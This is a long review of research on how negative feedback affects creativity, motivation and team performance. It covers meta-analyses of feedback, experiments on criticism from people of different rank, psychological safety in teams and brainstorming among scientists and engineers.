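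Amabile argues that expecting to be evaluated makes people's work less creative because it reduces their interest in the task. Fong and colleagues' averages give her little support, since even people who had received a bad evaluation were not reliably less interested than others. But the participants in these studies did not necessarily expect to be judged before they started, so her explanation could still be right for people who do.

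### Agreement and disagreement with the 1996 result

In both meta-analyses, effects varied widely around the average. Negative feedback increased interest in 24 of the 45 samples that compared it with neutral or no feedback, reduced it in 17 and made no difference in four. Fong and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie between -1.32 and 1.20, so the average is almost useless for predicting how one critic's feedback will affect one recipient.

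Whether feedback was positive or negative mattered in their meta-analysis but not in Kluger and DeNisi's. The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Praise can make people enjoy a task more without improving their performance, and the low average effect of praise in the 1996 figures suggests that this often happens.

The agreement on the value of instructions is weaker than it looks. Fong and colleagues state in their abstract that negative feedback seems less demotivating when it includes details on how to improve. In the analysis that assumes one true effect across studies, such feedback raised interest by 0.30 compared with neutral or no feedback. When the true effect is allowed to vary, the gain shrinks to 0.07, and the kinds of feedback no longer differ significantly. Only six samples tested feedback with such details. Telling people how to improve is still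 sensible advice, but it rests more on evidence about performance than about interest.

The two meta-analyses suggest opposite ways to deliver feedback. Kluger and DeNisi found that people performed better when feedback came from a computer. Fong and colleagues found that negative feedback on paper, on a screen or in a recording lowered interest by 0.49 compared with neutral or no feedback, while negative feedback given in person had practically no effect (0.01). This difference was significant under both methods. Perhaps a computer keeps people's minds on the task, while a person can soften bad news with a friendly manner. But only eight samples in this comparison used feedback not given in person, and the difference disappeared when negative feedback was compared with positive feedback instead.

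All the feedback in Fong and colleagues' studies was false, and experimenters decided at random who would hear bad news. This isolates the effect of bad news well, but it removes the main reason for criticism, that the critic may have noticed a real mistake. The critics were also experimenters whom participants would not meet again, and they nearly always gave feedback once, immediately after the task. A supervisor who comments on someone's work every week for three years could do much more good or much more harm.

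### Feedback on learning, and whether people accept it

Later research has mostly confirmed that feedback improves performance on average. CEBMa quotes an average effect of *d* = 0.73, which the education researcher John Hattie obtained from 23 earlier meta-analyses, and presents Kluger and DeNisi's 0.41 as confirmation. Both effects are positive, but Kluger and DeNisi's is little more than half the size of Hattie's.

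In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) combined 994 effects from 435 individual studies of student learning. They found an average effect of 0.48, much closer to the 1996 figure than to Hattie's earlier one. About 17 per cent of the effects were negative, less than half the share Kluger and DeNisi found. Studies of learning may more often include feedback that tells students what to correct, which would explain some of the difference.

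Their results also partly support feedback intervention theory, because feedback that gave students a lot of information about the task and how to approach it had a far larger effect (0.99) than simple reward or punishment (0.24). Feedback had smaller effects on motivation than on knowledge and skills, which fits Fong and colleagues' finding that criticism has no consistent effect on interest.

A more recent meta-analysis, *Examining the relationship between supervisory feedback characteristics and employee feedback processing* (Zyberaj, 2026), combined 24 studies of how employees respond to feedback from their supervisors. The outcomes were how employees perceived the feedback, whether they accepted it, and whether they wanted and intended to act on it. Across 26 characteristics of the supervisor and the feedback, the average correlation with these outcomes was 0.36. Credibility, the most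 studied characteristic, had one of the stronger correlations, as did the quality of the feedback, whether it was positive or negative, and how supportive the supervisor was.

In Kluger and DeNisi's theory, rejecting the message is one way to get rid of an unpleasant gap, and it is easy when the critic lacks credibility. Zyberaj's results fit this, but correlations can't show that credibility makes people accept feedback. An employee who accepts a criticism for some other reason may afterwards think better of the critic. Zyberaj also didn't study performance, and an employee can accept a criticism and intend to act on it without producing better work.

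## Negative feedback on creative work, who gives it and what it is aimed at

Kluger and DeNisi's theory predicts that criticism of the task will help more than criticism of the person, but most of their data came from tasks that need no creativity. Later researchers have tested the prediction on creative work, usually by criticizing people's first attempt and measuring how creative the next one is.

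### Criticism from superiors, peers and subordinates

Yeun Joon Kim was a software engineer at Samsung before he became a management researcher. In an article from Rotman, the Toronto business school where he earned his doctorate, he recalls that people in the industry criticized every aspect of a product during development. They believed this would improve the product, but Kim wondered whether it did.

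Kim and Kim (2020), in *Does Negative Feedback Benefit (or Harm) Recipient Creativity?*, argue that the effect of negative feedback on creativity depends on whether the critic ranks above, below or beside the recipient. They first studied 225 people in creative jobs, such as product development and marketing, at a Korean health food company (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Criticism and creativity*, 2020). According to Rotman, all of them had received negative feedback from a superior, a peer or a subordinate in their latest quarterly reviews. Two months later, Kim and Kim measured the employees' creativity at work.

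They then ran a laboratory experiment with undergraduates at a North American university, randomly assigning each student the role of supervisor, subordinate or peer. Each student proposed a solution to an organizational problem, read neutral or negative feedback supposedly from someone in one of the other positions or from a fellow peer, and then solved three more problems. Independent judges rated these later solutions for creativity.

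In both studies, negative feedback from subordinates made supervisors more creative, while negative feedback from superiors or peers made people less creative.

Kim and Kim explain this by two ways people may react to hearing that their work falls short of a standard. They may concentrate on "task processes", looking for a better strategy, or on "meta-processes", dealing with a threat to themselves. Suppose an assistant tells her supervisor that his plan for a trade fair is unimaginative. He has little to fear from her, so he can concentrate on improving the plan. If he says the same about her plan, she may worry about her next pay rise instead. Colleagues often compete for the same promotions, so criticism from them can also feel threatening.

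Reports of the laboratory experiment's size differ. Rotman, writing before publication, gives about 250 students, the Institute for Public Relations gives 356, and Cambridge Judge Business School gives 365. The last two figures look like the same number with two digits swapped. If about 360 students were spread evenly over the six combinations of role and feedback, each combination had about 60, and a comparison of two combinations would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.5. With 250 students, the chance would be about 62%. At either size, the experiment was larger than most in this field.

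### What rank stands for

In the laboratory, the students who heard criticism from a subordinate were playing supervisors, so the experiment cannot show whether people take criticism better when it comes from below or whether people who feel powerful take all criticism better. Kim and Kim's explanation suggests that the recipient's power matters, since they argue that powerful people pay less attention to their relationships with others and more to their goals. An experimenter could test this by having some students play middle managers who hear the same criticism from either a subordinate or a director.

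The field study has a different problem, because nobody assigned rank or feedback at random. Employees with weak ideas may attract criticism from their bosses and go on having weak ideas. Subordinates take a risk when they criticize upwards, so they may mainly criticize supervisors who listen, who may be more creative anyway. These tendencies could produce the same pattern even if criticism had no effect.

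The laboratory experiment avoids this problem, but its supervisors had no real power and its subordinates had no real pay to lose. NYCU's *Psychological State Matters* (2020), a short academic review, reasonably argues that Kim and Kim should have used people with work experience, such as MBA students. It also criticizes the field study for measuring creativity with a questionnaire from 2001, since work has changed since then. A more serious limitation is that such questionnaires record an impression of an employee rather than the quality of particular ideas.

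The result for peers is hard to reconcile with the study in which criticism from an imagined fellow union member helped people find a creative settlement. Competition could explain the difference, since colleagues may be competing for the same promotion, while union members would all benefit from a raise. This explanation fits the company results better than the laboratory results, because the students who played peers had no real promotion to compete for.

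Other field research suggests that criticism from superiors does not always do harm. *Does the leader's negative feedback benefit employees' creative process engagement?* (2023) reports that Chinese employees engaged more in creative work after negative feedback from their leaders, and attributes this to a wish to make a good impression. However, engagement is effort, and more effort does not necessarily produce better ideas.

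Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Exploring the effects of negative supervisory feedback on creativity* (2024), surveyed 513 research and development employees at seven technology companies. The link between a supervisor's criticism and creativity depended on whether employees saw the criticism as a challenge or a threat. This supports Kim and Kim's idea of two reactions but suggests that rank doesn't determine which one occurs. The finding is a correlation, and people who are good at creative work may feel less threatened by criticism.

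Kim and Kim advise supervisors to give criticism after a creative task rather than in the middle of it. They also suggest comparing people with their own earlier performance instead of with their colleagues. Neither study varied the timing or the comparison. Kluger and DeNisi provide some support for the second suggestion, as they found that feedback helped more when it showed people how they had changed since earlier attempts.

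### Informing and controlling

Critics of any rank can choose the style of their feedback. The management researcher Jing Zhou tested how this style affects creativity in a laboratory experiment published in 1998. Informational feedback tells people how they are doing and leaves them to decide what to do about it, while controlling feedback stresses what they must or should achieve. For example, "Your ideas were less original than most" is informational, but adding "and you must do better" makes it controlling.

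Zhou also varied whether the feedback was positive or negative and how much freedom people had in doing the task. The most creative ideas came from people who received positive feedback in an informational style and had a lot of freedom. Because this group's feedback was positive, the result doesn't show that politely worded negative feedback is better than none.

*You must be creative!*, a thesis at Texas A&M University, tested a similar combination. Participants solved open-ended problems before and after receiving feedback. The feedback was positive, negative or neutral, and its style supported their autonomy, controlled them or did neither. It had no overall effect on creativity. Style seemed to matter only in a later analysis that accounted for how difficult participants had found the first problem, which is weak evidence because the analysis was chosen after seeing the data. Participants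 who had been more creative were more interested in the task afterwards, so interest may result from creative success as well as contribute to it.

The content of feedback may matter more than its tone. *Effects of feedback on individual creativity in social learning* describes an experiment with 125 people that distinguished verdicts on their work from information about it. The verdicts affected creativity by changing people's interest in the task and how accurate they thought the feedback was. Adding information changed the effect of a negative verdict on both.

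### The person or the task

*The effect of negative feedback hierarchy on creativity* (Liu, Zhao and Pang, 2025) more directly compared criticism of people with criticism of their work, in three experiments with a total of 264 university students.

| Students | Conditions, assigned at random | Measured besides creativity |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Criticism of the person, criticism of the work, no feedback | Positive and negative feelings |
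| 72 | Criticism of the person, criticism of the work | Changes of strategy, motivation |
| 97 | Criticism of the person for everyone, then help with emotions, with strategy or with both | |

One of the creative tasks was to list unusual uses for everyday objects. Students who had received negative feedback about their work listed more uses afterwards, and more original ones, than students who had received it about themselves. The first group's positive feelings also fell less, and they changed their strategy more. This agrees with the earlier group experiment, in which criticizing ideas led to more creativity than criticizing the people who proposed them.

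The advantage that Liu and colleagues report is over personal criticism, not over silence, so it doesn't show that criticism of the work helped.

Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to investigate why the two groups differed. This method estimates how much of a difference between groups disappears after adjusting for a third measure. No significant difference in creativity remained after they adjusted for changes of strategy, but this happens easily in small samples. Positive feelings accounted for part of the difference. The researchers measured feelings and strategies in different experiments, so they could not compare the two explanations in the same people.

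The experiment with 97 students is better evidence about causes because students were randomly assigned to different kinds of help. The help with emotions was cognitive reappraisal, or learning to see an upsetting event differently. After personal criticism, students who had help with strategy increased the number of solutions they found to realistic problems more than students who had help with emotions. Students who had both kinds of help improved most, with more answers on both tasks and more varied solutions to the realistic problems.

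People who receive harsh criticism may therefore benefit more from an idea of what to try next than from consolation. But only the number and variety of answers improved, not their originality. The experiment also had no group that received no help, so it can't show whether reappraisal had any benefit.

### Confidence and beliefs about ability

People may cope better with criticism if they are confident in their creative ability (creative self-efficacy) or believe that ability grows with effort (a developmental mindset). In *Exploring the Interplay Between Creative Self-Efficacy, Mindset, and Creativity*, Liu, Pei and Pang (2025) expected confident people to respond to criticism with better ideas if they had this mindset, and with more ideas, but not better ones, if they did not.

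The researchers recruited 122 students at a university in eastern China and excluded five who had realized the feedback was false. The remaining 117, about three quarters of them women, filled in questionnaires on confidence and mindset. They then had two minutes to list unusual uses for each of two objects, and five minutes to solve an everyday problem, such as what to do about classmates who keep interrupting in class. After a five-minute break, they all read that an anonymous evaluator had found their creativity "below average" and their answers limited and unoriginal. They then repeated the tasks with new objects and a new problem. The whole session took about 25 minutes.

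The researchers tested six times whether the link between confidence and improvement depended on mindset, and the table shows the interaction coefficients. A positive coefficient means that confidence went with more improvement in students with a stronger developmental mindset, and a negative coefficient means the opposite.

| Change in | Unusual uses | Everyday problem |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 0.01 (*p* = .93) | -0.14 (*p* = .04) |
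| Originality | 0.16 (*p* = .13) | 0.24 (*p* < .01) |
| Variety | -0.10 (*p* = .51) | -0.07 (*p* = .39) |

The two significant results match the predictions. Among students with a weak developmental mindset, each additional standard deviation of confidence was associated with an increase of 0.21 in the standardized number of solutions. Among students with a strong developmental mindset, it was associated with an increase of 0.29 in originality, though this was not quite significant by itself (*p* = .06).

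If there were no real effects, six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about one time in four, but two or more only about three times in a hundred. The lack of an uncriticized comparison group is therefore a bigger problem than chance. Every student received negative feedback, and confident students with a certain mindset might have improved in the same way on a second round of tasks without it.

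Part of the improvement that seems to come from a developmental mindset may be regression to the mean. Students with a stronger developmental mindset gave less original solutions before the feedback (*r* = -.21) but not after it (*r* = -.05). Students who began with low originality generally gained most (*r* = -.53), as expected when a single problem measures originality imprecisely, because an unusually low score tends to be followed by a more typical one.

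The average scores show no sign of harm from the criticism. Originality in the unusual uses task rose by about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is more than chance would easily explain but could be due to practice.

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Trait and State Creative Self-Efficacy on Creative Behavior*, found no sign that people with lasting confidence in their creativity respond differently to feedback on it. They told 84 students, at random, that their creativity was high or low. The feedback raised or lowered the students' confidence that they could give novel answers, and it affected the originality of their next answers but not their number or variety. With about 21 students in each combination of lasting confidence and feedback, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between confident and less confident students.

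Tao and colleagues conclude that praise raised originality while criticism did not significantly lower it, but their experiment can show only that the two groups diverged, not which one changed. Students listed uses for objects before the feedback and invented metaphors after it, so the researchers standardized the scores to make the two tasks comparable. If they did this across all students, as is usual, the average change must be zero, and the praised group's average can rise only if the criticized group's falls.

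Confidence may also matter less for creative performance than self-reports suggest. In a separate sample of 1,539 students, Tao and colleagues found that confidence correlated at .44 with self-reported creative achievements, but at only .10 with performance in the unusual uses task.

### Feedback compared with no feedback

In a 2026 experiment at the University of Texas at Arlington, 308 psychology undergraduates developed ideas for community projects that address psychological problems. They were randomly assigned to receive either no feedback or positive or negative feedback, worded as a statement or a question.

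Students who received feedback were no more creative than those who did not. Positive and negative feedback led to ideas of similar quality and elegance, and students accepted both about equally. Feedback worded as statements led to slightly more original ideas than feedback worded as questions. Phrasing criticism as questions to make it gentler may therefore not help, although one small effect among several tests could easily be due to chance.

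Positive and negative feedback had similar effects, and this null result is more informative than most in the field. If the conditions were about equal in size, the comparison had roughly 120 students on each side and a more than 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.5. It could still have missed a small effect. The study also tested only simple changes of wording, so it is weak evidence about feedback that explains in detail what is wrong.

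### New problems in place of second drafts

In ordinary creative work, people usually revise a draft after someone criticizes it. Kim and Kim's students instead moved on to different problems, and the students in the experiments on confidence received new objects or an entirely new task. They could apply a general lesson, such as looking for less obvious answers, but could not repair the idea the critic had rejected. These experiments therefore don't test the most obvious way criticism might improve creative work.

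False feedback has a similar limitation because it cannot identify a real flaw. A student with excellent ideas who changes her approach in response may end up with worse ones. Students may also ignore feedback they find implausible. Liu, Pei and Pang excluded only the five who said they had noticed the deception, so others who doubted the feedback may have stayed in the sample.

Listing uses for a sock also leaves out much of what creative workers do. Li et al. (2026) argue that researchers have neglected the stage at which people identify the problem to be solved, and that feedback may affect creativity by helping people identify it. In nearly all the laboratory tasks, the experimenter supplied the problem. A critic who tells a designer that she has misunderstood what customers need could be very useful to her, but counting uses for a sock would not measure that benefit.

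One session is also too short to show whether people get used to a critic, learn to trust them or start to avoid them. Kim and Kim's field study does not have several of these limitations, because employees heard real criticism from people they knew and had two months to act on it, but the criticism was not randomly assigned.

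## Psychological safety in teams

People learn to trust a critic, or start to avoid them, over months of working together. Management researchers study this through psychological safety, a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks. Unlike evaluation apprehension, it describes a whole team rather than one person. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which make it hard to separate cause from effect. But the people surveyed usually have reputations to lose and colleagues they will see again, unlike students who meet for a 20-minute experiment.

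### Fifty-one teams in a furniture company

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) studied 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. The teams built chairs, sold furniture, ran departments or developed new products. Questionnaires were completed by 427 team members. Edmondson also asked two or three managers outside each team, who received its work, to rate the team separately.

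Team members rated seven statements about safety from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). One was "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you", and agreeing with it counted against safety. Others were "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues" and "It is safe to take a risk on this team". The remaining four were about whether members reject people for being different, whether it is hard to ask for help, whether anyone would undermine a colleague's efforts, and whether the team values each person's skills.

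If psychological safety is a property of teams, members of the same team should give similar answers about it. They did to some extent, since about 39 per cent of the variation was between teams. The rest was within teams, so a team with a good average can still have a member who feels unsafe.

### Criticism in a safe team

The seven statements cover what happens to people who speak up, not whether members criticize each other's ideas. Someone who brings up a "tough issue" will often be criticizing somebody's work. A team could therefore score high with a lot of criticism or very little. Edmondson distinguishes safety from cohesiveness because members of a close-knit group may be unwilling to challenge one another.

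Her questionnaire also measured learning behaviour, which includes asking for feedback, discussing errors and experimenting. Two of the seven statements about learning behaviour concern open disagreement. One is that members often speak up to test assumptions, and the other, which counts against learning, is that the team handles differences of opinion privately. If safety meant politeness, safe teams should have scored low on both.

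People who feel safe in a team can respond well to criticism. A member of a team that stained furniture parts told Edmondson that when workers at the next stage pointed out drips on a part, the team thanked them and removed the drips. Previously, members had responded by looking for something the critic had done wrong. The member said the team had changed because it now believed its critics wanted a good product and were not trying to put anyone down.

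In a team that prepared brochures, by contrast, one member said the leader didn't want to know if things were going badly. Another said people were put down for being different. Members rarely asked each other questions and complained that they got no honest feedback. Edmondson had chosen both teams because their scores for learning behaviour were extreme, so the interviews illustrate her theory but don't test it.

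She also observed two teams developing new products. One tried many designs at once and kept asking outsiders for their opinions. The other worked out a single solution in detail, abandoned it and started on the next. Some members of the second team did not want to question the assignment because they feared how management would react. Trust within the team might not have removed that fear, since the managers were not part of the team.

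### From safety to performance

Edmondson proposes that psychological safety makes people more willing to engage in learning behaviour, which improves the team's work. Team members and outside managers both rated learning and performance, so we can compare how strongly each group's ratings correlated with safety.

| Correlation of psychological safety with | Members' ratings | Outside managers' ratings |
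|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Team performance | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The correlations with the members' own ratings are probably too high. Someone who is happy with the team may rate it well on everything, and the statements about safety and learning overlap. For example, being able to bring up tough issues (safety) is close to not having to settle disagreements in private (learning). The managers' ratings avoid the first problem, and the correlations with them are still substantial. With only 51 teams, though, the true correlation for performance, measured at 0.47, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7.

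To test the path from safety through learning to performance, Edmondson used regression, which estimates how many points one rating rises when another is a point higher. She took safety and learning from the members and performance from the managers:

- Teams a point higher in safety were 0.76 points higher in learning behaviour.
- Teams a point higher in learning behaviour were 0.80 points higher in performance.
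- Teams a point higher in safety were 0.67 points higher in performance.

When she entered safety and learning in the same model, the coefficient for learning was 0.60 and still significant, while the one for safety dropped to 0.25 and was not significant (*p* = .42). She concluded that safety is related to performance through learning. The figures fit that conclusion but don't rule out other routes, because the safety coefficient could plausibly be anything from about -0.4 to 0.9.

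Edmondson also asked members how confident they were that their team could do its job. In the members' ratings, this confidence no longer predicted learning once she controlled for safety. The comparison somewhat favored safety, because answers to her seven statements about safety correlated well with one another, while answers to her three about confidence did not.

The outside managers judged whether the team satisfied its customers, did superb work, avoided serious errors and kept improving. A team can do all of that without having an original idea, and nobody counted or rated ideas, so evidence about creativity has to come from other studies.

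### What the pooled studies found

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Some studies related each person's feeling of safety to their own results, and others compared whole teams. The table shows the average correlations, with the number of samples in brackets. Frazier and colleagues adjusted the correlations upwards to allow for the imprecision of questionnaires.

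| Correlation of psychological safety with | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 (15) | 0.52 (21) |
| Information sharing | 0.52 (19) | 0.50 (9) |
| Task performance | 0.43 (18) | 0.29 (33) |
| Voice | 0.31 (8) | |
| Creativity | 0.13 (10) | 0.29 (8) |

Voice means making suggestions for improving how work is done, so it is closer to fluency than to originality. Among individuals, safety was moderately related to voice but only weakly related to creativity, perhaps because people who feel safe say more of what they think without having more unusual thoughts. The correlation with creativity was 0.13, which corresponds to less than 2 per cent of the variation. For teams the figure was about 8 per cent, but chance could explain the difference.

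These averages are also likely to be too high. Only 13 per cent of the correlations that Frazier and colleagues collected used different sources for the two measures, such as an employee who rated safety and a supervisor who rated performance. Correlations were 27 per cent higher when the same people supplied both measures at the same time than when both the people and the times differed. A correlation of 0.50 from a single survey would thus fall to about 0.39, so most of the relation would remain, as it did in Edmondson's company.

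The source of the ratings made no detectable difference for creativity, so this bias doesn't seem to have inflated the creativity figure. It did matter for individual task performance, where other features of the studies mattered as well:

| Individual task performance | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|
| Published studies | 0.54 |
| Unpublished studies | 0.19 |
| Subjective measures, such as a supervisor's rating | 0.40 |
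| Objective measures, such as course results | 0.07 |
| Countries where people tend to avoid uncertainty | 0.78 |
| Other countries | 0.29 |

The gap between published and unpublished studies suggests that researchers or journals have left weak results unpublished. The contrast between subjective and objective measures is less secure than it looks. It would be even more damaging if it held, since it would mean that employees who feel safe impress their supervisors without performing better. But when Frazier and colleagues adjusted for the studies' other features, the difference ran in the opposite direction, going by their own description of the coding. Among teams, the type of measure made no significant difference.

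The 0.78 figure comes from only four samples. Without them, the average for individuals would be close to the 0.29 found for teams, which is probably the better estimate of how safety and performance are related.

Even studies with independent ratings of performance rely on people's own reports of how safe they feel. A later review, *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, covered 217 studies. All of them used self-report, and none observed behaviour. Asking people is a reasonable way to measure a belief, but an observer could record whether they actually raise problems.

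### Disagreement about the work and friction between people

Research on team conflict is more closely related to criticism than research on safety alone, because it measures how much team members disagree. Task conflict is disagreement about the work, and relationship conflict is friction between people. Two designers who argue over whether a chair needs arms have a task conflict. If one of them thinks the other is arrogant, they have a relationship conflict. The distinction resembles the one between criticizing an idea and criticizing its author, but people can also disagree without criticizing each other, such as when each proposes a different chair.

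A meta-analysis by De Dreu and Weingart (2003) found that teams with more task conflict or more relationship conflict performed worse. This contradicted the advice managers have often heard, that task conflict is good for teams and only relationship conflict is bad. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) combined more studies and found that relationship conflict still went with poorer performance, but task conflict had practically no relation to it on average. Task conflict had a more favorable relation to performance in studies where it was only weakly correlated with relationship conflict.

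One possible reason is that arguments about work easily turn personal. The designer whose chair loses its arms may conclude that her colleague has never respected her, and the team then has personal conflict as well as task conflict. A survey at the end of the project would show a lot of task conflict in a team that did badly, even if the disagreement about the chair was useful at first.

Bradley and colleagues (2012) found that task conflict was associated with better performance only in teams with high psychological safety. This suggests that a team needs both disagreement and safety. The result is consistent with the experiment in Cambridge, where encouraging criticism helped cooperative groups and harmed competitive ones.

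But the researchers assigned neither safety nor conflict, so the result is a correlation. Safe teams may have argued with more evidence and fewer insults, which a survey question about the amount of disagreement would miss. Teams that were doing well may also have remembered their quarrels as frank discussions. The study measured performance, not originality, so it doesn't show that safe teams got better ideas from their disagreements.

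More recent work on conflict does measure creativity. HEC Paris' *Not All Team Fights Kill Creativity* summarizes a 2023 paper by Brad Harris and three colleagues on 70 teams that developed new products. The paper examines who was involved in a conflict, especially "critical members", whom others depend on for essential information.

Task conflict involving critical members was associated with greater creativity, but only in teams whose members reported shared goals. Harris and his colleagues found this even after accounting for all other task conflict in the team. They think such conflict makes the whole team stop and reconsider what it is doing, which is worth the effort only if members want the same outcome. They infer that much of what earlier studies counted as team conflict does little for creativity, which might help explain why the average relation in those studies was so weak.

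Relationship conflict involving critical members weakened the team's cohesion and, in turn, its creativity. These effects were smaller when those members had high emotional intelligence, meaning they could handle tensions between people.

Like the survey research on safety, this study cannot establish that the conflicts changed the teams' creativity. Trying something new may instead have given the teams' central people more to disagree about. It is also unclear from the HEC Paris summary who criticized whom. In a conflict "involving" an experienced engineer, she could have attacked a beginner's proposal or the beginner could have attacked hers, and the two might have quite different effects on how many proposals the beginner makes later.

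### Does success make teams feel safe?

The most serious objection to this research is that success may produce safety. Members of a team with delighted customers have little reason to blame each other and plenty of time to reflect on their work. Such a team would score high on safety, learning and performance, just as it would if safety had caused the success. Edmondson measured everything at about the same time and acknowledges that her design cannot show causation. She also thinks safety and learning influence each other, because each risk that goes unpunished makes the next one seem safer.

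Some researchers have measured psychological safety first and the outcome later. Frazier and colleagues could compare these studies with ones that measured both at the same time for 12 relationships, and the delay made a significant difference only for job satisfaction. So a passing good mood on the day of the survey is unlikely to explain the results. But the delay doesn't show that safety led to the outcome, since a team may have felt safe in March because it was already successful, and still be successful in June.

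Researchers also can't assume that a safe team stays safe. Frazier and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues (2012) in which people's ratings of psychological safety six weeks apart correlated at only 0.27. Either the feeling changes quickly or the questionnaire measures it poorly. If it changes quickly, a manager may learn little from a survey about how people will react to criticism two months later.

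Experiments would establish the direction of causation, but Edmondson doubts that a laboratory can produce real psychological safety. In her view, people take a long time to form beliefs about how their colleagues will react, and the consequences have to matter to them. She is probably right that trust which takes years to develop can't be created in a half-hour session. The remaining option is to run experiments that change something in real teams.

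### Too much safety

Another objection is that a team can have too much psychological safety. *The limits of psychological safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) reports five studies in which very high levels seemed to harm the performance of routine tasks. The harm was smaller where members felt collectively accountable for results. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Cappelli says, for example, that nobody wants a nurse to try something different when giving medicine. He adds that creative jobs also have limits on what people are supposed to do.

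A reviewer for Psych Safety, a website for practitioners, disputes the finding in the site's entry on *The Limits of Psychological Safety*. The reviewer objects that nursing is complex work rather than routine, and that the downturns at high levels of safety are very small, rest on few data and conflict with the researchers' own statistical models. The website has an obvious interest in the concept, but the statistical complaint is serious, because few teams score near the top of a scale and a handful of unusual ones can change the shape of the curve there.

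The same website's entry on *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations* describes a larger study with similar findings, based on more than 170,000 responses from teachers at 545 New York City public schools over three years. Schools with higher psychological safety were less likely to meet their federal performance target, while schools where teachers felt more accountable were more likely to. Schools with relatively low safety and relatively high accountability did best. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that without accountability people may use their freedom to complain about things that don't affect the work. However, safety in these schools was never low in absolute terms, so the study provides little evidence about places where people are afraid to speak.

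Neither study is much of an argument against safety during idea generation, because giving medicine and meeting a federal target require reliability, whereas a team looking for ideas wants some members to depart from the usual way. The studies are better evidence against the belief that a manager should always try to raise safety further. They also suggest that a team should combine safety with high standards, which usually requires somebody to say when the work isn't good enough.

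### A trial with managers

Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe ran a large randomized trial at a global healthcare company to raise psychological safety. *Psychological Safety and Engagement in Teams*, their 2021 registration of the study, lists two possible ways to do this: making employees feel they belong to the team, and dealing with obstacles to the team's work.

Managers in two of the trial's three groups received emails encouraging regular one-to-one meetings with each team member, while the third group served as a comparison, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety*. In one of the treated groups, the emails asked managers to treat employees as individuals and let them use the meetings to say what was important to them and where they needed support. The trial included over 1,000 teams with more than 7,000 employees, according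 to a 2022 version of *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*.

Castro and colleagues report that meetings focused on employees' psychological needs increased psychological safety. Their trial is much better evidence than the surveys that managers can influence safety. In the meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, teams that had good relations with their leader also felt safer, but the correlation dropped from 0.44 to 0.15 when different people rated the leader and the safety. The trial randomly assigned managers to receive different emails, so employees' general contentment cannot explain the difference. Contentment could still affect their answers after the meetings, since people whose manager has just taken an interest in them may describe the whole team more kindly.

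The trial supports the first part of Edmondson's argument, that what a leader does affects how safe people feel. The evidence for the next part, that feeling safe affects people's ideas, still comes mainly from comparisons between existing teams. In the May 2025 revision of their paper, Castro and colleagues use data on more than 500 teams and 4,300 employees to show that teams whose members feel safe voicing ideas are also more innovative, perform better and are more stable. Like Edmondson's comparisons, theirs don't establish whether safety leads to these outcomes or the outcomes make people feel safer.

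If the treated teams in a trial became more innovative, the reason would still be in some doubt. Psychological safety might have increased, but a private meeting where an employee can say what she needs may also give her a chance to mention an idea she would never raise in front of the team. Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording where people first raise their ideas and how colleagues respond. If safety is responsible, people in the treated teams should also propose more ideas in team meetings, and keep doing so after colleagues criticize one.

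## Studies of working researchers, and the setting of alignment research

Most of the experiments on criticism used students, and the surveys of psychological safety covered employees in general rather than researchers. A few psychologists have studied scientists and engineers at work. One of them, Kevin Dunbar, recorded what happened to scientists' ideas when colleagues challenged them.

### Scientists and advertisers at 3M

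Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, recruited scientists and advertising staff at Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing (now 3M). Everyone brainstormed comparable problems both alone and in a group of four, so the experimenters could compare each group's ideas with the pooled ideas that the same four people had produced alone. In the Yale experiment, different students had worked alone and in groups.

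Of the 24 groups, 23 had more ideas when their members worked alone. Twelve groups were scientists and twelve were advertisers, so working alone produced more ideas in at least eleven groups from each profession. If it made no difference how people worked, a result this lopsided in favour of working alone would occur about once in 670,000 experiments.

The advantage of working alone was larger when the group session came first. Dunnette and colleagues concluded that taking part in a group inhibits people even when nobody is allowed to criticize. Practice is a simpler explanation for the effect of order, since people may do better in their second session. But practice can't explain the overall advantage of working alone, because the experimenters balanced the order.

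Scientists, like students, evidently produce fewer ideas in groups than when working alone. But Dunnette and colleagues banned criticism in every session, so their experiment doesn't show how scientists respond to it.

Participants in such experiments usually work on problems that don't matter to them. Dornburg, Hendrickson and Davidson, in *Individual and group electronic brainstorming in an industrial setting*, therefore gave employees of Sandia, a US national laboratory, a difficult problem their organization faced. The employees typed their ideas, so they should have mostly avoided waiting for a turn. Individuals still produced at least as many ideas as groups.

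### Training engineers to defer judgment

Min Basadur, George Graen and Stephen Green (1982) tested whether people in industrial research can learn to defer judgment. They worked with an engineering department that did applied research for a large company. Sixteen people received training, 16 received a placebo and 13 received neither. The training taught people to produce ideas before evaluating them when finding a problem, when solving it and when putting the solution into practice.

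According to the abstract in Basadur's *Innovation Research Creative Problem Solving 1982*, a list of abstracts of his papers, trained engineers had a stronger preference for producing ideas before judging them, did so more often, and were better at finding problems, both right after the training and two weeks later at work. The abstract lists no improvement in how well they solved problems. But with 16 people in each of two groups, a difference must reach about *d* = 0.72 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement.

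The engineers' better performance at finding problems is the most interesting result, because most laboratory experiments supply the problem and so cannot measure this skill. But deferred judgment was only one part of the training. The engineers might have improved just as much from being told to spend time on the problem before looking for solutions.

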